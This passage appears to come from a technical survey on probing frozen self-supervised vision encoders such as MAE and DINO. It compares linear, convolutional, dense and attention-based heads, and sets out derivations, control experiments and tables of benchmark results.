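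Dilution also affects masked models that don't reconstruct pixels. CAPI, which predicts features instead and has no class token, scored 76.2% with a plain average and 82.4% with learned weights. On MAE, learned weights helped most with classes that differ in small details, raising the ViT-B from 45.8% to 65.9% on bird species and from 31.8% to 58.8% on car models.

The gain might come from training extra weights on the labels, but another experiment suggests otherwise. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues averaged MAE's patch tokens with weights taken from a DINO encoder's attention, without training the weights at all, and got 70.9%. Weights from MAE's own attention worked worse:

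- The average attention of the class token gave 67.8%.
- The most concentrated of the class token's attention maps gave 66.3%.
- The attention of the patch at the centre of the image gave 65.2%.

So it isn't enough to concentrate on a few patches; they have to be the right ones.

Wang and colleagues found something similar in MAE-Tiny, their smallest model. They added a pretraining objective that trained the attention maps in its last block to match those of an MAE ViT-B. The linear score rose from 23.3% to 42.0%, and the fine-tuned score from 78.0% to 78.4%. This is weaker evidence for dilution than the DINO weights, because the added objective changed the encoder's features as well as its attention.

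### Useful features that are not linear

A learned weighted average can't tell us much about non-linear features. With linear-layer weights w and a constant b for some class, the score is

w · (Σ_i s_i z_i) + b = Σ_i s_i (w · z_i) + b

This head still takes a weighted sum of the patch tokens and changes only the weights, so a gain from it suggests dilution. To look for non-linear features, we could keep the pooled vector unchanged and replace the linear layer with a small non-linear network. Any gain would have to come from information already in that vector.

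The cleanest experiment would use one encoder and one training recipe to test a plain and a learned average, each with a linear and a non-linear classifier. Existing experiments cover only parts of this design.

He et al. came closest to testing non-linearity alone. They retrained only the classifier and the two-layer network inside the last block of the ViT-L, and got 79.1%, compared with 73.5% for the linear probe. That network processes each token separately. If the classifier reads the class token, as they describe, it can't gather new information from the patches, so the 5.6-point gain would reflect non-linear features in a single vector. But some of the gain may come from the retrained network's size, about 8.4 million weights, or from its longer and more heavily regularized training.

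Przewięźlikowski and colleagues tried richer heads on the ViT-B. Replacing the linear function t with a deeper non-linear network gave 71.5–71.7%, no better than the original 71.6%. A standard attention probe with 12 separate weightings reached 75.4%, but one with a single weighting reached only 71.4%, even though it also transforms the tokens. The benefit seems to come from combining several averages that emphasize different parts of the image, which again suggests dilution. A head that first let the patch tokens exchange information through a trained attention layer scored 74.8%, but it changes both the pooling and the features, so its score doesn't show which change helped.

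Kaltampanidis, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2025), in *Which Direction to Choose?*, compared frozen MAE and DINO encoders on two tasks without transforming their tokens. For image classification, they trained a linear yes-or-no classifier for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using vectors of the class token from the last block. For segmentation, they trained similar classifiers on patch tokens to recognize objects, parts, materials, scenes and textures in regions of an image. They weighted positive and negative examples equally, so guessing would score 0.5.

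On classification, DINO scored 0.946, while most of the MAE vectors scored about 0.5. On segmentation, both encoders reached a best accuracy of 0.721, and the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.645 for MAE and 0.684 for DINO. MAE's patch tokens were nearly as good as DINO's, but its class token was far worse, as we would expect if dilution is the main problem.

The chance-level score for MAE's class token can't accurately measure what the token contains. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues got 67.8% accuracy on 1,000 classes with a linear probe on the same kind of token. Kaltampanidis and colleagues themselves got an accuracy of 0.812 from one of the MAE vectors by comparing each image with the average of 500 examples from each class. Their linear classifiers probably trained badly, perhaps because of the scale of the features. Layer normalization alone raised the accuracy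 of one DINO vector from 0.714 to 0.940.

The segmentation comparison also has a weakness, because the two encoders differed in both patch size and network size. The DINO encoder was a ViT-S with 8-pixel patches and 21 million weights, and the MAE encoder was a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches and 86 million weights. DINO's smaller patches help it label regions, but MAE has the advantage of a larger network.

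### How much each explanation accounts for

For a ViT-B, dilution is the best-supported explanation. In the experiments of Przewięźlikowski and colleagues, MAE's class token scored 8.8 points below DINO's. One learned weighted average reduced the gap to 5.0 points, a little over 40%. With several learned weightings, Psomas and colleagues got 75.6% for MAE and 77.8% for DINO, a gap of 2.2 points, compared with 9.6 when the two models were linearly probed. Dilution would then account for about three quarters of the gap, but this is an upper estimate, because this head has more trained parameters than a linear probe and its weights depend non-linearly on the tokens.

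Dilution matters less in larger encoders. A single learned average added 7.0 points over the class token for the MAE ViT-S but only 1.1 for the ViT-H. Specialization in the last blocks seems to matter more in the larger models, where Alkin and colleagues saw a stronger decline with depth. Between their MAE ViT-L and ViT-H, the linear score rose from 77.5% to 78.2% while the k-NN score fell from 60.6% to 58.1%.

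Training the pretrained ViT-L for a few more epochs without labels, using a joint-embedding loss on its later blocks, raised its linear score to 82.8% and its k-NN score to 81.5%. The encoder therefore needed little further training to supply much of what the linear probe had missed, though that training could have improved both the features and the way the class token collects them.

For MAE-Tiny, matching the attention maps recovered 18.7 of the 38.8 points separating it from MoCo v3-Tiny. The rest of the gap probably has more to do with the weak higher layers, which the single-block decoder may have made worse. The decoder-depth experiment shows that specialization can lower a ViT-L's score by up to 8.0 points, but the default decoder already avoids this, so that loss isn't part of the remaining gap.

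The contribution of non-linear features is the hardest to measure. The best available estimate is the 5.6 points that He and colleagues gained on the ViT-L, which is probably too high because the training recipe changed.

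## Convolutional heads on frozen patch tokens

A linear probe reduces the patch tokens to one vector before applying its trained weights. For MAE, this step loses much of the class information because that information is spread across the patches. A convolutional probe applies its trained weights to the whole grid of tokens and then pools.

The convolutional probe has no standard design, so researchers choose the number of layers, the width, the type of pooling and the direction in which the filters slide. Few studies compare a convolutional head directly with both a linear probe and fine-tuning.

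### Building the head

A plain version for a ViT-B and a 224 × 224 image works as follows.

1. Run the image through the frozen encoder and drop the class token, which leaves 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each.
2. Put the tokens back where their patches were. This gives a 14 × 14 grid with 768 channels, much as a colour photograph is a grid with three channels.
3. Apply a convolution with a 3 × 3 kernel. At each position it takes the token there and its eight neighbours, multiplies each of the nine by its own weight matrix and adds up the results. Every position uses the same nine matrices.
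4. Normalize the output and apply a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 if the head has a second layer.
6. Average the grid over its positions and train a linear layer on the resulting vector to score the classes.

If u stands for the offset from a position to itself or one of its neighbours, and K_u for the matrix that belongs to that offset, the output of step 3 at position p is

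y_p = Σ_u K_u z_{p+u} + a

where z_{p+u} is the token at position p + u and a is a trained constant. At the edge of the grid some neighbours are missing. The head usually fills in zeros for them, which keeps the output at 14 × 14.

Each token stands for 16 × 16 pixels, so a 3 × 3 kernel covers 48 × 48 pixels, a little under 5% of the image. A second layer widens this to 80 × 80 pixels. In a convolutional network that starts from pixels, nothing outside this window could affect the output. But patch tokens have already exchanged information through attention in every block of the encoder, as Przewięźlikowski and colleagues describe, so a token from one corner of the image may hold information about the opposite corner.

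The kernel therefore doesn't limit the information about the image available to the head, but it does let the head combine tokens according to their layout. For example, the head can treat the neighbour on the left differently from the one on the right, or respond when a token that resembles a wheel lies below one that resembles a car door. The encoder's attention can also combine tokens this way, but it learned to do so from the pretraining loss, whereas the head learns from the labels.

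### When a convolution is only a linear probe

Without the non-linear function in step 4, the convolution adds almost nothing. To see this, leave out step 4 and average the outputs over all N = 196 positions:

(1/N) Σ_p y_p = (1/N) Σ_p Σ_u K_u z_{p+u} + a

Now take one offset u at a time. As p runs over the grid, p + u runs over it too, so apart from the edges each K_u multiplies the same sum of tokens, which is N times their average z̄. The expression becomes

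(Σ_u K_u) z̄ + a = M z̄ + a

The nine matrices have merged into one, M, so the last layer computes W(M z̄ + a) + b = (WM) z̄ + (Wa + b). This is a linear probe on the averaged patch token, with weights WM.

The edges make a small difference. A token in the interior of the grid falls inside nine windows, a token on an edge inside six and a corner token inside four. The exact average is

(1/N) Σ_q M_q z_q + a

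where M_q adds up only those matrices K_u that ever multiply token q. For the 144 interior tokens M_q equals M, while for the 48 edge tokens and 4 corner tokens some matrices are missing. The head is still linear, but it can treat the margins of the photograph differently from the middle, for instance by giving less weight to places where the main object rarely appears.

A 1 × 1 convolution applies one matrix to each patch token without using its neighbours, so there are no edge effects and the equality is exact. The result is the linear probe that Lowe and colleagues train on the average of the patch tokens.

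Batch normalization leaves a convolutional head linear, as it does a linear probe, but layer normalization makes it non-linear because the amount of rescaling depends on the token. A narrow convolution can be weaker than a linear probe. With 128 output channels, the matrix WM has rank at most 128, while a linear probe on a ViT-B can use all 768 directions.

The equality is about what the head can compute, but training may still find better weights for one version than for the other. In *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, Wang and Zhang (2026) show how large that effect can be. They trained a head that processes the patch tokens of a frozen MAE ViT-B one after another, and proved that its output is a weighted sum of the tokens whose weights depend only on each token's place in the sequence. With the patches in reading order, the head scored 63.6% on ImageNet,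 against 58.1% for a linear probe on the patch average. With the tokens in a random order that kept changing, it scored 64.0%.

When the patch tokens are in random order, the head's weights fall on arbitrary tokens, so the head is effectively a linear probe on the average token with noise added. It can't use any information that the plain probe lacks, yet it scored almost six points higher. The most likely reason is the training recipe. Wang and Zhang trained every head for five epochs at a single learning rate, and other groups get about 66% from a linear probe on the same average.

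Once both heads are well trained, a convolutional head can beat the linear probe on the patch average only through non-linearity, pooling that treats positions differently, or border effects. A head that flattens the grid into one long vector, for example, treats positions differently because its last layer has separate weights for each position.

### Why the non-linear step comes before pooling

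Suppose one channel measures how much a patch looks like a beak. In a photograph of a bird, two patches have the value 3, and the other 194 vary at random between −1 and 1. The two beak patches raise the average by 6/196, or about 0.03, but the average of the random values varies by about 0.04 from one photograph to the next, so no classifier can reliably detect the beak from the average.

Now suppose the head subtracts 1 from each patch's value and applies ReLU before it averages. All the random values become 0, and the two beak patches become 2. The average is 4/196, about 0.02, when there is a beak and exactly 0 when there is none. A 1 × 1 convolution can do this because the threshold applies to each token separately.

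*Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* (2025) shows the same thing for a masked autoencoder trained on bird sounds. It compares several heads on the model's frozen features, using one data set of recordings (HSN) and mean average precision, which is high when a model ranks the correct species above the others. With the large version of the encoder, a small non-linear network applied to the average of the tokens scored 15.2%, because it couldn't recover the information lost in averaging. A head that compared every token with a set of learned vectors, called prototypes, scored 50.0%, not far below the 55.3% of full fine-tuning.

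### Comparisons with linear probes

In *Unmute the Patch Tokens*, Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most direct comparisons, using sound instead of photographs. They trained linear, convolutional, attention and prototype heads, as well as small non-linear networks, on the same six frozen encoders. The encoders split a spectrogram, which shows the frequencies present at each moment, into patches, so a ten-second clip gives a grid of 64 time steps by 8 frequency bands.

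The convolutional head beat a linear probe on the class token for Audio-MAE, which reconstructs hidden parts of the spectrogram, but did clearly worse than the probe for BEATs, which predicts a discrete code for each hidden part. The BEATs result doesn't contradict the derivation, because the two heads had different inputs. A convolutional head contains the linear probe on the patch average as a special case, but it doesn't use the class token and may not be able to recover the information in it.

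Prototype heads, which did best in *Unmute the Patch Tokens*, are similar to the convolutional probe. They compute the cosine similarity between each prototype and every token, keep each prototype's highest value across the grid, and pass these maxima to a trained linear layer. This is a 1 × 1 convolution on tokens scaled to equal length, followed by max pooling. Max pooling provides the non-linearity and suits recordings in which a quiet sound occupies a few patches.

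Wang and Zhang tested an unusual convolutional head on images. It sorts the patch tokens by a learned score, then slides a one-dimensional filter along the sorted list, so adjacent tokens in the list may come from opposite sides of the photograph. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds. CUB is a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and DINOv2 is a joint-embedding successor of DINO.

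| Frozen encoder and task | Linear, patch average | Linear, class token | Sorted tokens and convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ImageNet | 58.1 | 56.7 | 66.6 |
| MAE, CUB birds | 19.4 | 28.9 | 31.6 |
| MAE, car models | 17.6 | 16.6 | 33.9 |
| DINOv2, CUB birds | 68.6 | 89.5 | 71.2 |
| DINOv2, car models | 75.1 | 87.5 | 74.2 |

With MAE, the convolutional head beat both linear probes, but with DINOv2, whose pretraining loss acts on the class token, it scored far below the linear probe on that token. The head's ImageNet gain with MAE is probably overstated, since better-trained linear probes on the same encoder reach 66% to 68%, about the same as the convolutional head.

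Yu, Marnane and colleagues (2026) found in *Neonatal Hypoxic-Ischaemic Encephalopathy Classification from the EEG and HRV Signals* that a convolutional head did worse than a linear probe on the same frozen encoder. They pretrained masked autoencoders on thousands of hours of recordings from newborns, one on brain activity (EEG) and one on heart-rate variability (HRV), and used them to grade brain injury caused by a lack of oxygen around birth. Each five-minute window becomes 30 tokens of 256 numbers. Their main measure is the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

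With a frozen heart-rate encoder, the convolutional head scored substantially lower than the linear probe on the validation data. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the head's smaller capacity, since it has only a few hundred weights. Their linear probe flattens all 30 tokens into one vector of 7,680 numbers instead of averaging them, so it has separate weights for every moment of the recording.

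The direction of the filters may also have hurt performance. They slide along the 256 numbers within each token, not along the 30 time steps. Convolutions suit data whose neighbouring entries are related, but the order of the numbers in a token is arbitrary. Shuffling them the same way in every token, and adjusting the encoder's weights to match, would give an equally good encoder on which this head would behave differently.

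Fine-tuning made up part of the difference. When Yu and colleagues also trained the top two encoder layers, the model with the convolutional head matched the linear probe on the validation data. On recordings from a separate study, the fine-tuned model reached an AUC of 0.804, against 0.824 for the linear probe. They had only about 200 labelled hours to train on, and fine-tuning more layers generally lowered the validation score.

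When the whole network was trained on the larger EEG data set with each of five heads, including linear, convolutional and small non-linear ones, the AUCs were all between 0.9635 and 0.9672. Fine-tuning can reshape the tokens to suit whichever head is used, so the choice of head matters much less than with a frozen encoder.

### Heads that label every patch

Classification needs one answer per image, so the head has to pool the patch tokens. A dense head keeps the tokens in their grid because dense tasks need an answer at every location, such as the type of object that each pixel belongs to (semantic segmentation) or its distance from the camera.

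The simplest dense head is a 1 × 1 convolution with one output channel per class. It applies the same linear classifier to each of the 196 tokens, and interpolation then enlarges the 14 × 14 map of scores to the size of the image. Researchers call this a linear probe for segmentation. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues, 2026) uses this head with batch normalization before it.

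Their results show that a classification score can't substitute for a dense one. They measured segmentation on ADE20K, a set of labelled scenes, by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which for each class divides the area where prediction and label agree by the area that either covers, then averages over classes. With a ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-1K, MAE scored 78.4% on classification with an attention probe and 31.6 mIoU with the linear dense head. CAPI scored 4.5 points higher than MAE on classification but only 0.3 higher on segmentation. data2vec 2.0 scored 1.1 points higher than MAE on classification but 4.2 lower on segmentation. Of these four, DINOv2 scored highest on both, with 83.8% and 45.7 mIoU.

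*LeVLJEPA* (Kuhn, Serra and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among encoders trained on images with captions. Three pretraining objectives gave about the same linear-probe accuracy on the whole-image vector, but the paper's proposed objective did better at segmentation, which depends on the patch tokens.

Larger dense heads use several convolutions and enlarge the grid in stages. As an extreme example, *Vision Transformers for Dense Prediction* (2021) rebuilds the tokens into image-like grids at several resolutions and combines them step by step in a convolutional decoder. This design was meant to give the best predictions, not to test a frozen encoder, and such a decoder can learn a great deal by itself.

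*Evaluating self-supervised echocardiographic representations across downstream extraction strategies for left-ventricular segmentation* (Majchrowska and Teare, 2026) compares dense heads of different sizes on heart ultrasound videos in which experts had traced the left ventricle. The encoder is a frozen DINOv3 ViT-S, pretrained on ordinary images, which turns a 512 × 512 frame into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens with 384 numbers each. The linear head is a 1 × 1 convolution followed by interpolation. The small decoder has a width of 128 and four upsampling stages with convolution, batch normalization and ReLU, followed by a 1 × 1 convolution.

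The table gives the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap between the predicted and traced regions divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is perfect. It also gives the average error in the ejection fraction calculated from the predicted regions. The ejection fraction is the percentage of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat.

| What they trained | Dice | Error in ejection fraction (points) |
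|---|---|---|
| Nothing (hand-written rules) | 0.684 | 13.01 |
| 1 × 1 convolution, encoder frozen | 0.853 | 14.07 |
| Small decoder, encoder frozen | 0.906 | 9.65 |
| Small decoder and last encoder block | 0.910 | 10.26 |
| Small decoder and last two encoder blocks | 0.911 | 9.57 |
| U-Net, a convolutional network trained on the labels | 0.915 | 9.72 |

Replacing the linear head with the decoder raised the Dice score by 0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.050 to 0.055). Training the last two encoder blocks as well added another 0.005, and the change in ejection-fraction error was indistinguishable from zero. Majchrowska and Teare conclude that the frozen tokens already held most of the information about the ventricle, and that the linear head's score underestimated how much they held.

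The evidence for the gap between the two frozen heads is strong because both used the same tokens and training settings. Coarse resolution is unlikely to explain the gap, since the experts' tracings are on a 112 × 112 grid and each token covers only about 3.5 of those pixels in each direction. The comparison with the hand-written rules is less informative because they score a patch by how dark it is, how close it is to the centre and how much it changes over time, none of which comes from DINOv3's tokens.

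Majchrowska and Teare repeated the tests with an encoder they had adapted to ultrasound without labels. The linear head scored 0.838 and the decoder 0.902. Here the two heads took their input from different layers. The linear head used a final output with only five channels, while the decoder used an earlier, richer layer. Part of the decoder's gain may therefore come from the layer rather than the head.

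### When the head learns the task itself

A convolutional probe's score is misleading when it reflects what the head learned from the labels more than what the encoder learned without them. A large enough head can act as an image classifier itself. Trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs, it could reach a respectable score on tokens that preserve the image but carry no useful organization.

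The U-Net in the heart study reached a Dice score of 0.915, so the training set is large enough for a convolutional network to learn the task directly from the labels. Majchrowska and Teare didn't test their decoder on an untrained encoder, so we can't tell how much of its 0.906 score depended on DINOv3's pretraining.

To measure what a convolutional head can do without pretraining, a researcher can train it on an encoder with random weights, using the same recipe as for the pretrained encoder. A random encoder still passes on information about the image, because its layers mix the pixels without erasing them.

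Yu and colleagues ran this control with their linear head. On the heart-rate data, the head stayed close to chance on a random encoder however many labels it had, but reached an AUC of 0.78 on the pretrained encoder with only a fifth of the training data. On the EEG data, the random encoder gave 0.79 with a tenth of the labels and 0.88 with 70% of them, while the pretrained encoder levelled off at 0.96 to 0.97. Without the control, the whole EEG score might be credited to pretraining, although a linear layer on untrained features already achieved most of the gain over chance (0.5). The control matters even more for a convolutional head, which can learn more by itself.

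Subtracting the random encoder's score doesn't give the exact contribution of pretraining, because a head that classifies an image correctly on random features may use quite different evidence on good ones. But if two encoders differ by three points and the same head on a random encoder scores within five points of both, the difference between them is hard to interpret.

Raw patches give a similar control without an encoder. Each patch has 768 colour values, the same as the width of a ViT-B token, so a photograph's pixels form a 14 × 14 grid with 768 channels and the same head fits unchanged. Unlike tokens from a random encoder, raw patches haven't exchanged any information, so a 3 × 3 kernel receives information only from a 48 × 48 pixel window.

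Shuffling the tokens tests whether the head uses their layout. The researcher assigns the tokens to random places in the grid, with a new order for every image, and retrains the head. A head trained on the normal grid would do badly on shuffled tokens even if it could have learned to manage without the layout. If the score hardly drops after retraining, the gain over a linear probe comes from processing individual tokens, not from combining neighbours. A 1 × 1 convolution with average pooling gives the same score with or without shuffling. Shuffling doesn't remove all information about position, because the tokens may still carry traces of the encoder's position embeddings.

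Patch order made almost no difference to Wang and Zhang's sequential head on ImageNet. The head scored 63.6% in reading order, 63.4% in one random order used for all images and 64.0% in an order that kept changing. On the CUB birds dataset, which has far fewer training images, it scored 6.7% in reading order and 28.4% in the changing order. The fixed order had let the head fit the training photographs closely by giving weight to particular positions, and this didn't carry over to new photographs. A convolution is less prone to this overfitting than a head that flattens the grid, because it shares its weights between positions.

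A sweep of head sizes shows whether the result depends on the arbitrary choice of head. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues used a simple version to check their linear-probe comparisons of MAE encoders, replacing the linear classifier with networks of two and three layers while keeping the input, the learning-rate search and the number of training steps the same. For a convolutional head, the sweep would vary the width and the number of layers, and include a 1 × 1 kernel to separate the effect of non-linearity from that of neighbouring patches.

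If the score levels off quickly as the head grows, the head has probably extracted what is easy to extract. If the score keeps rising, no single head size gives the right measure. The score seems to keep rising for Wang and Zhang's frozen MAE. A small transformer head, which mixes the tokens through attention, scored 61.0% on the CUB bird dataset, and a wider one scored 70.1%. With DINOv2, the wider head raised the score only from 83.6% to 87.3%.

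### The assumptions that a head brings

Lüddecke and Ecker (2025) object in *Characterizing Vision Backbones for Dense Prediction with Dense Attentive Probing* that complex dense heads add many parameters and their own inductive biases, or built-in assumptions about the solution. A convolution assumes that nearby tokens are related and that a pattern means the same thing everywhere in the image. An encoder whose tokens fit those assumptions scores higher than one that holds the same information in another form.

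Salehi, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) show in *CLIP Meets Model Zoo Experts* how much the head can change a comparison. They froze several versions of CLIP, an encoder trained to match photographs with captions, and tested each with a 1 × 1 convolution and with two larger convolutional heads, DeepLabv3 and PSPNet. One version was trained further on captioned photographs at higher resolution. Another was also trained on labels that other models had generated for segmentation, depth and surface direction. The table gives mIoU on PASCAL VOC, a segmentation data set with 20 classes. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network.

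| Encoder | 1 × 1 convolution | DeepLabv3 | PSPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, original CLIP | 18.7 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| ViT-B, more captions | 62.5 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| ViT-B, captions and generated labels | 73.4 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| ResNet-50, original CLIP | 47.0 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| ResNet-50, more captions | 34.8 | 73.7 | 74.2 |
| ResNet-50, captions and generated labels | 40.3 | 75.8 | 75.6 |

For the ViT-B, the generated labels added 11 points with the linear head but about 3 with either larger head. For the ResNet-50, the original CLIP was the best of the three with the linear head and the worst with either larger head. The ranking is the same with both larger heads, which suggests that the precise design matters less than the step from a linear head to a non-linear one that combines locations.

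The objection is sound, but it also applies to a linear head. Such a head assumes that a weighted sum of the numbers in one token gives the answer at that location or, for classification, that evidence adds up evenly over the image. Majchrowska and Teare point out that a low score may come from a weak representation, a probe that is too weak, or a mismatch between the two. No single head, small or large, can separate these causes.

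Lüddecke and Ecker propose a small head that makes fewer assumptions. It gathers information for each location through attention, restricted by a mask that depends on distance. The head learns the size of this mask, whereas a 3 × 3 convolution covers a fixed area. It also works on grids of any size and resolution, so it can be used to compare encoders of different designs. Lüddecke and Ecker tested 18 encoders on separating individual objects, recognizing what is at each location and judging spatial layout. DINOv2 came first on all three tasks, ahead of encoders trained with captions or with segmentation labels.

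## Attention heads on patch tokens

A convolutional head combines each patch token with its neighbours. An attention head computes a weight for each patch token from the token itself, then takes a weighted average. This lets it give more weight to the few patches that show the object, wherever they are in the image. Attention heads are the main alternative to convolutional ones, and researchers have tested them on many more encoders.

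### The formula

Psomas and colleagues call their version efficient probing. For a ViT-B, let X be the matrix whose 196 columns are the patch tokens x_1 to x_196, each with 768 numbers. The head has M trained query vectors of the same length, u_1 to u_M.

1. Take the dot product of query u_j with every token, which gives 196 scores.
2. Turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with a_j = softmax(Xᵀu_j). The weight of patch i is a_ij = exp(x_i · u_j) / Σ_k exp(x_k · u_j).
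3. Average the tokens with these weights and multiply the result by a trained matrix: y_j = W_j Σ_i a_ij x_i. The matrix W_j reduces the 768 numbers to 768/M, so 24 if there are 32 queries.
4. Join y_1 to y_M into one vector y of 768 numbers and compute the class scores Wy + b, as in a linear probe.

Training adjusts the queries, the matrices W_j (together called the value projection) and the classifier's W and b. The encoder stays frozen.

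Suppose one query responds to beaks, and its score is 6 for the two patches that show a beak and 0 for the other 194. Since exp(6) is about 403, the two beak patches together get 806/(806 + 194), or 81% of the weight. In a plain average they would get 1%.

The attention weights depend on the tokens, so the head is not linear. If every query is zero, all patches get the same weight and the head becomes a linear probe on the patch average. With a single query, W_1 merges into the classifier W, because W(W_1 z) = (W W_1)z. This leaves the learned weighted average that Przewięźlikowski and colleagues used to raise the MAE ViT-B to 71.6%.

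### Selecting patches or combining neighbours

A convolution has a separate matrix for each offset, so a token's effect depends on its place in the window. An attention head doesn't use positions directly, so if we shuffle the tokens, their weights move with them and the output y stays the same. Position can still matter indirectly, through information the tokens retain from their position embeddings.

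An attention head with two queries can find a wheel in one corner of the image and a car door in another, and the classifier adds up the evidence. The head cannot directly check that the wheel is below the door, which a 3 × 3 kernel can do if the two patches are adjacent. The softmax also discards most information about how many patches match a query. The output y_j is nearly the same whether query j strongly matches two patches or twenty, whereas the averaged output of a convolutional head grows with the number of matching patches.

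How much the choice of head matters depends on the task. *When Do Cheap Probes Predict Expensive Training?* (2026) compares thirteen heads on encoders for three-dimensional CT scans. All thirteen led to the same conclusion about size, density, texture and disease, but the main results use a position-aware head because predicting location needs spatial information.

Some heads fall between the two designs. Wang and Zhang trained one that learns an order for the patch tokens and gives each place in the order a fixed weight. On the frozen MAE ViT-B, it scored 70.3% on ImageNet, 5.6 points above their best fixed-order head. Choosing which patches get the large weights therefore helped a lot, even though the weights could not vary.

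### From the Context Autoencoder to efficient probing

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022) introduced an attention probe for masked models in *Context Autoencoder for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*. They argued that an ImageNet label describes only some of the patches, so a plain average of the patch tokens is a poor input for a classifier. The encoder's class token doesn't solve this, because masked pretraining uses it mainly to improve the patch tokens. They therefore added a new class token, trained on the labels, as the query. It gathers information from the patch tokens with 12 separate weightings and passes the result to a linear classifier.

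With this head, the MAE ViT-B rose from 67.8% to 74.2%, and BEiT, a masked method that predicts a discrete code for each hidden patch, rose from 37.6% to 49.4%. DINO gained only 0.5 points and MoCo v3 only 0.8. Pretraining length also mattered less with this head. When MAE pretraining went from 300 to 1,600 epochs, the linear score rose by 6.3 points, the attention score by 3.1 and the fine-tuned score by 0.7. Much of the linear gain from longer pretraining may therefore have come from making class information already in the patch tokens easier to access.

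Later groups changed the design or adopted it for new kinds of encoder. V-JEPA, a joint-embedding method for video, adds a small non-linear network after the weighted average. *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) reports a 17-point gain for such models on Kinetics-400, a set of videos of human actions, and explains that nothing in their pretraining requires the features to be linearly separable. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (Darcet, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2025) uses an attention probe for all its classification tests because its model, CAPI, produces no single vector for the whole image.

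When Psomas and colleagues presented efficient probing at ICLR 2026, there were about a dozen attention heads with different parts. They rewrote these heads in one notation and tested which parts were necessary. The table gives top-1 ImageNet accuracy in percent, and all results use the same frozen MAE ViT-B.

| Head before the linear classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Patch average | 66.7 |
| Patch average and value projection | 68.0 |
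| One query, no projections | 71.7 |
| 12 queries, no value projection | 72.1 |
| 12 queries with key and value projections | 75.1 |
| 12 queries with value projection (efficient probing) | 75.1 |
| 32 queries with value projection (efficient probing) | 75.6 |

Standard multi-head attention also has a key projection. For each weighting, it multiplies the tokens by a matrix K_j, which leaves 64 numbers per token, and compares them with a 64-number query q_j. Because (K_j X)ᵀq_j = Xᵀ(K_jᵀq_j), this is the same as comparing the full tokens with K_jᵀq_j, a vector of 768 numbers. Efficient probing trains that vector directly as u_j, so 12 queries with 9,216 weights in total replace a key projection with about 590,000. Deleting the key projection but keeping the 64-number queries lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%, because each query could then be compared with only 64 of a token's 768 numbers.

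The value projection lets each query pass 64 learned combinations of the 768 numbers in its weighted average to the classifier. Without it, the classifier receives only a fixed slice of 64 of those numbers from each query, and the other 704 are lost. Removing the projection lowered the score of efficient probing by 3.0 points and the scores of two other multi-query heads by 2.7 and 3.1 points.

In the second row of the table, the value projection follows a plain average, so it merges into the classifier, as W_1 does. The gain of 1.3 points must therefore come from how the training went. A difference of about a point between two heads may not mean that one of them extracts more information.

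Adding queries helped only up to a point. Accuracy was 74.8% with 8 queries, 75.6% with 32 and 75.5% with 128.

### Where the class information sits

The next table, also from Psomas and colleagues, gives the ImageNet accuracy of several frozen encoders with a linear probe and with efficient probing. The fine-tuned scores come from the original papers, which used their own training recipes. SimMIM is a masked method that predicts pixels, like MAE, but it has no separate multi-block decoder. DiT generates images by removing noise step by step.

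| Encoder | Linear probe | Efficient probing | Gain | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE ViT-S | 47.4 | 64.6 | 17.2 | 80.6 |
| MAE ViT-B | 67.7 | 75.6 | 7.9 | 83.6 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.0 | 79.3 | 3.3 | 85.9 |
| SimMIM ViT-B | 51.5 | 65.1 | 13.6 | 83.8 |
| DiT-XL | 32.7 | 57.0 | 24.3 | – |
| DINO ViT-B | 77.3 | 77.8 | 0.5 | 82.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 83.2 | 84.0 | 0.8 | – |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 86.6 | 87.1 | 0.5 | – |

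For MAE and DINO, the linear probe uses the class token and the attention head uses only the patch tokens. DINO's nearly equal scores suggest that its class token already contains about as much usable class information as all its patch tokens together. MAE's patch tokens contain much more of this information than its class token, at least in the smaller models. In MAE's ViT-L, the class token contains most of it, and the attention head's gain over the linear probe shrinks to 3.3 points.

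The attention head doesn't close the gap to fine-tuning, which is still 6.6 points for the MAE ViT-L. The frozen tokens may lack the necessary information, or this head may be unable to extract it.

The linear score of the MAE ViT-B rises from 64.5% after block 9 to 67.7% after block 12, while the score of the attention head rises only from 75.4% to 75.6%. The last three blocks seem to make class information easier for a linear probe to use without adding more of it.

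Most of the useful patches show the object itself. When Psomas and colleagues replaced the weights of one query at a time with equal weights, accuracy dropped more for queries that had more of their weight inside the annotated box around the object. With eight queries on bird photographs, different queries focused on the beak, the tail and the feet, consistently from one image to the next.

### Results with fewer labels

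Efficient probing has about 1.4 million trained weights on a ViT-B, compared with 0.8 million for a linear probe, so it might need more labelled images. On their project page, Psomas and colleagues compare the two heads with full fine-tuning on an MAE ViT-B when only part of the ImageNet training set has labels.

| Share of labels | Linear probe | Efficient probing | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
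| 5% | 49.6 | 60.9 | 64.7 |
| 10% | 55.9 | 65.2 | 68.9 |
| 100% | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |

With 5% of the labels (about 64 images per class), the attention head closes three quarters of the gap between the linear probe and fine-tuning. With all the labels, it closes half. Fine-tuning benefits more from a large labelled set because it can use the labels to change the encoder.

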